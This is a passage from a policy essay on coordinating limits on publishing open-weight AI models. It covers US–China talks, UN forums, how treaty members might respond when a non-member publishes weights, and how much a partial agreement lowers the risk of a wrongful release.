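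If China and the United States both restricted open-weight models, many countries would have to rent their best AI from a few companies in those two countries. A foreign government could then cut off the service overnight, as happened with Fable 5 in June. War can also interrupt it. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, after which banks, payments and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

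This is a good argument against a broad ban but a weaker one against a narrow limit. The hospital in Peru could keep running every model already published and would miss out only on the newest models above the danger limit. That would hardly matter for keeping patient records, but it could matter a great deal for defending the hospital against attackers with access to newer models. Any limit should therefore come with a funded promise of access or protection for such users.

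Open weights also don't make a country fully independent. Someone has to supply the chips and electricity, and a hospital that runs an open model on a rented American server still depends on an American company, though the hospital can move the model to another server.

### Where diplomacy stands

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. At first the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

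At their September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

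Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel is supposed to let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But the White House has not defined an incident, and it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Washington might use the channel to report that criminals were attacking power stations with a Chinese open-weight model, but the weights would already be public by then.

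When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent told reporters afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Neither side announced any limit on publishing weights. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

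The American government openly opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed at the Shenzhen summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it.

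The United Nations has wider membership but no more power over releases. Its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. Governments, companies and other groups meet once a year at the Dialogue to discuss policy.

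In July 2025, China proposed a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, stressing practical cooperation, help for developing countries, and closer alignment of national rules and technical standards. Governments signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The organisation could help members agree on how to test open-weight models, but China did not propose giving it the power to stop a release.

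| Forum | What it can do | Does it cover releases? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views | Governments could discuss them, but have announced no rule |
| US–China incident channel | Carry warnings | Not clearly; "incident" has no public definition |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | It can study the risks but not approve or block a model |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss policy and look for common ground | It can discuss them but not bind anyone |
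| World AI Cooperation Organization | Support cooperation and common standards | Perhaps through standards; no blocking power in China's proposal |

### When a non-member publishes

Members could download a non-member's published weights and test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If a hosted version came out first, as with Kimi K3, they could start testing before the weights were public. They couldn't test models that the non-member kept private.

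Members' quickest useful response would be to help defenders. They could decide in advance which institute tests a new model, which software makers it contacts and who pays for urgent fixes. Members with stronger closed models could use them to look for the flaws the new model was likely to find. They would need to have improved DNA screening and disease monitoring before a model with dangerous biological skills appeared.

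Members could also put pressure on download sites, cloud companies and chip suppliers in their own territory, which would slow the model's spread but not stop it. Excluding the developer's paid services from their markets might make the developer more careful with its next release. But if the developer's government saw this as an attack on a national champion, it might become less willing to join.

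The harder decision is what members' own companies may publish once a non-member has released a model. A company that must withhold an equivalent model loses customers while protecting hardly anyone. Without relief, it would lobby its government to leave the treaty. But letting companies publish anything that matched an outsider's model would recreate the moving baseline in DeepSeek's policy. A reasonable compromise would let companies publish an equivalent model after common tests, but still require approval for models above the fixed danger level.

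The treaty would also have to stop companies from moving a release abroad. Otherwise, an American developer could train a model in California, transfer it to a subsidiary in a non-member state and publish it from there. Members could prevent this by applying the rule to any company under their jurisdiction that trained or controls the model.

### What a partial agreement could still achieve

In the earlier example, there was a 41% chance that at least one of the five developers would wrongly release a dangerous model. If four of them join an agreement, pool their evidence and make one common decision with a 2% chance of error, and the fifth stays out with its 10% chance unchanged, the chance of at least one wrongful release falls to 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 12%.

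If the outsider is careless and has a 50% chance of publishing, the same agreement lowers the overall risk only from 67% to 51%, and the members can't get it below 50% however careful they are. A partial agreement is therefore worth much more when the outside country shares some of the members' caution, and when its developers are months behind.

Negotiators also have to decide whether the agreement can take effect before particular countries join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade with non-members, and eventually every UN member joined.

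An AI agreement could likewise start with a few countries. However, each country that stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals reduced the damage directly, whereas a country that stops publishing dangerous models may achieve little if another publishes equivalent ones a week later. Members could therefore begin with duties that are useful whatever outsiders do, such as common tests, incident reports and plans for urgent fixes. Costly limits on their own developers could take effect once the agreement covered enough of the leading developers.

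The United States and China could start with even less. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching certain long-range missiles, including in tests, but neither needs the other's permission. The new incident channel could carry similar notices about planned releases of highly capable open-weight models, though with weeks of warning instead of hours. This would not require China to give up open weights or the United States to accept a global regulator. Other countries would benefit only if the two governments passed the warnings on.
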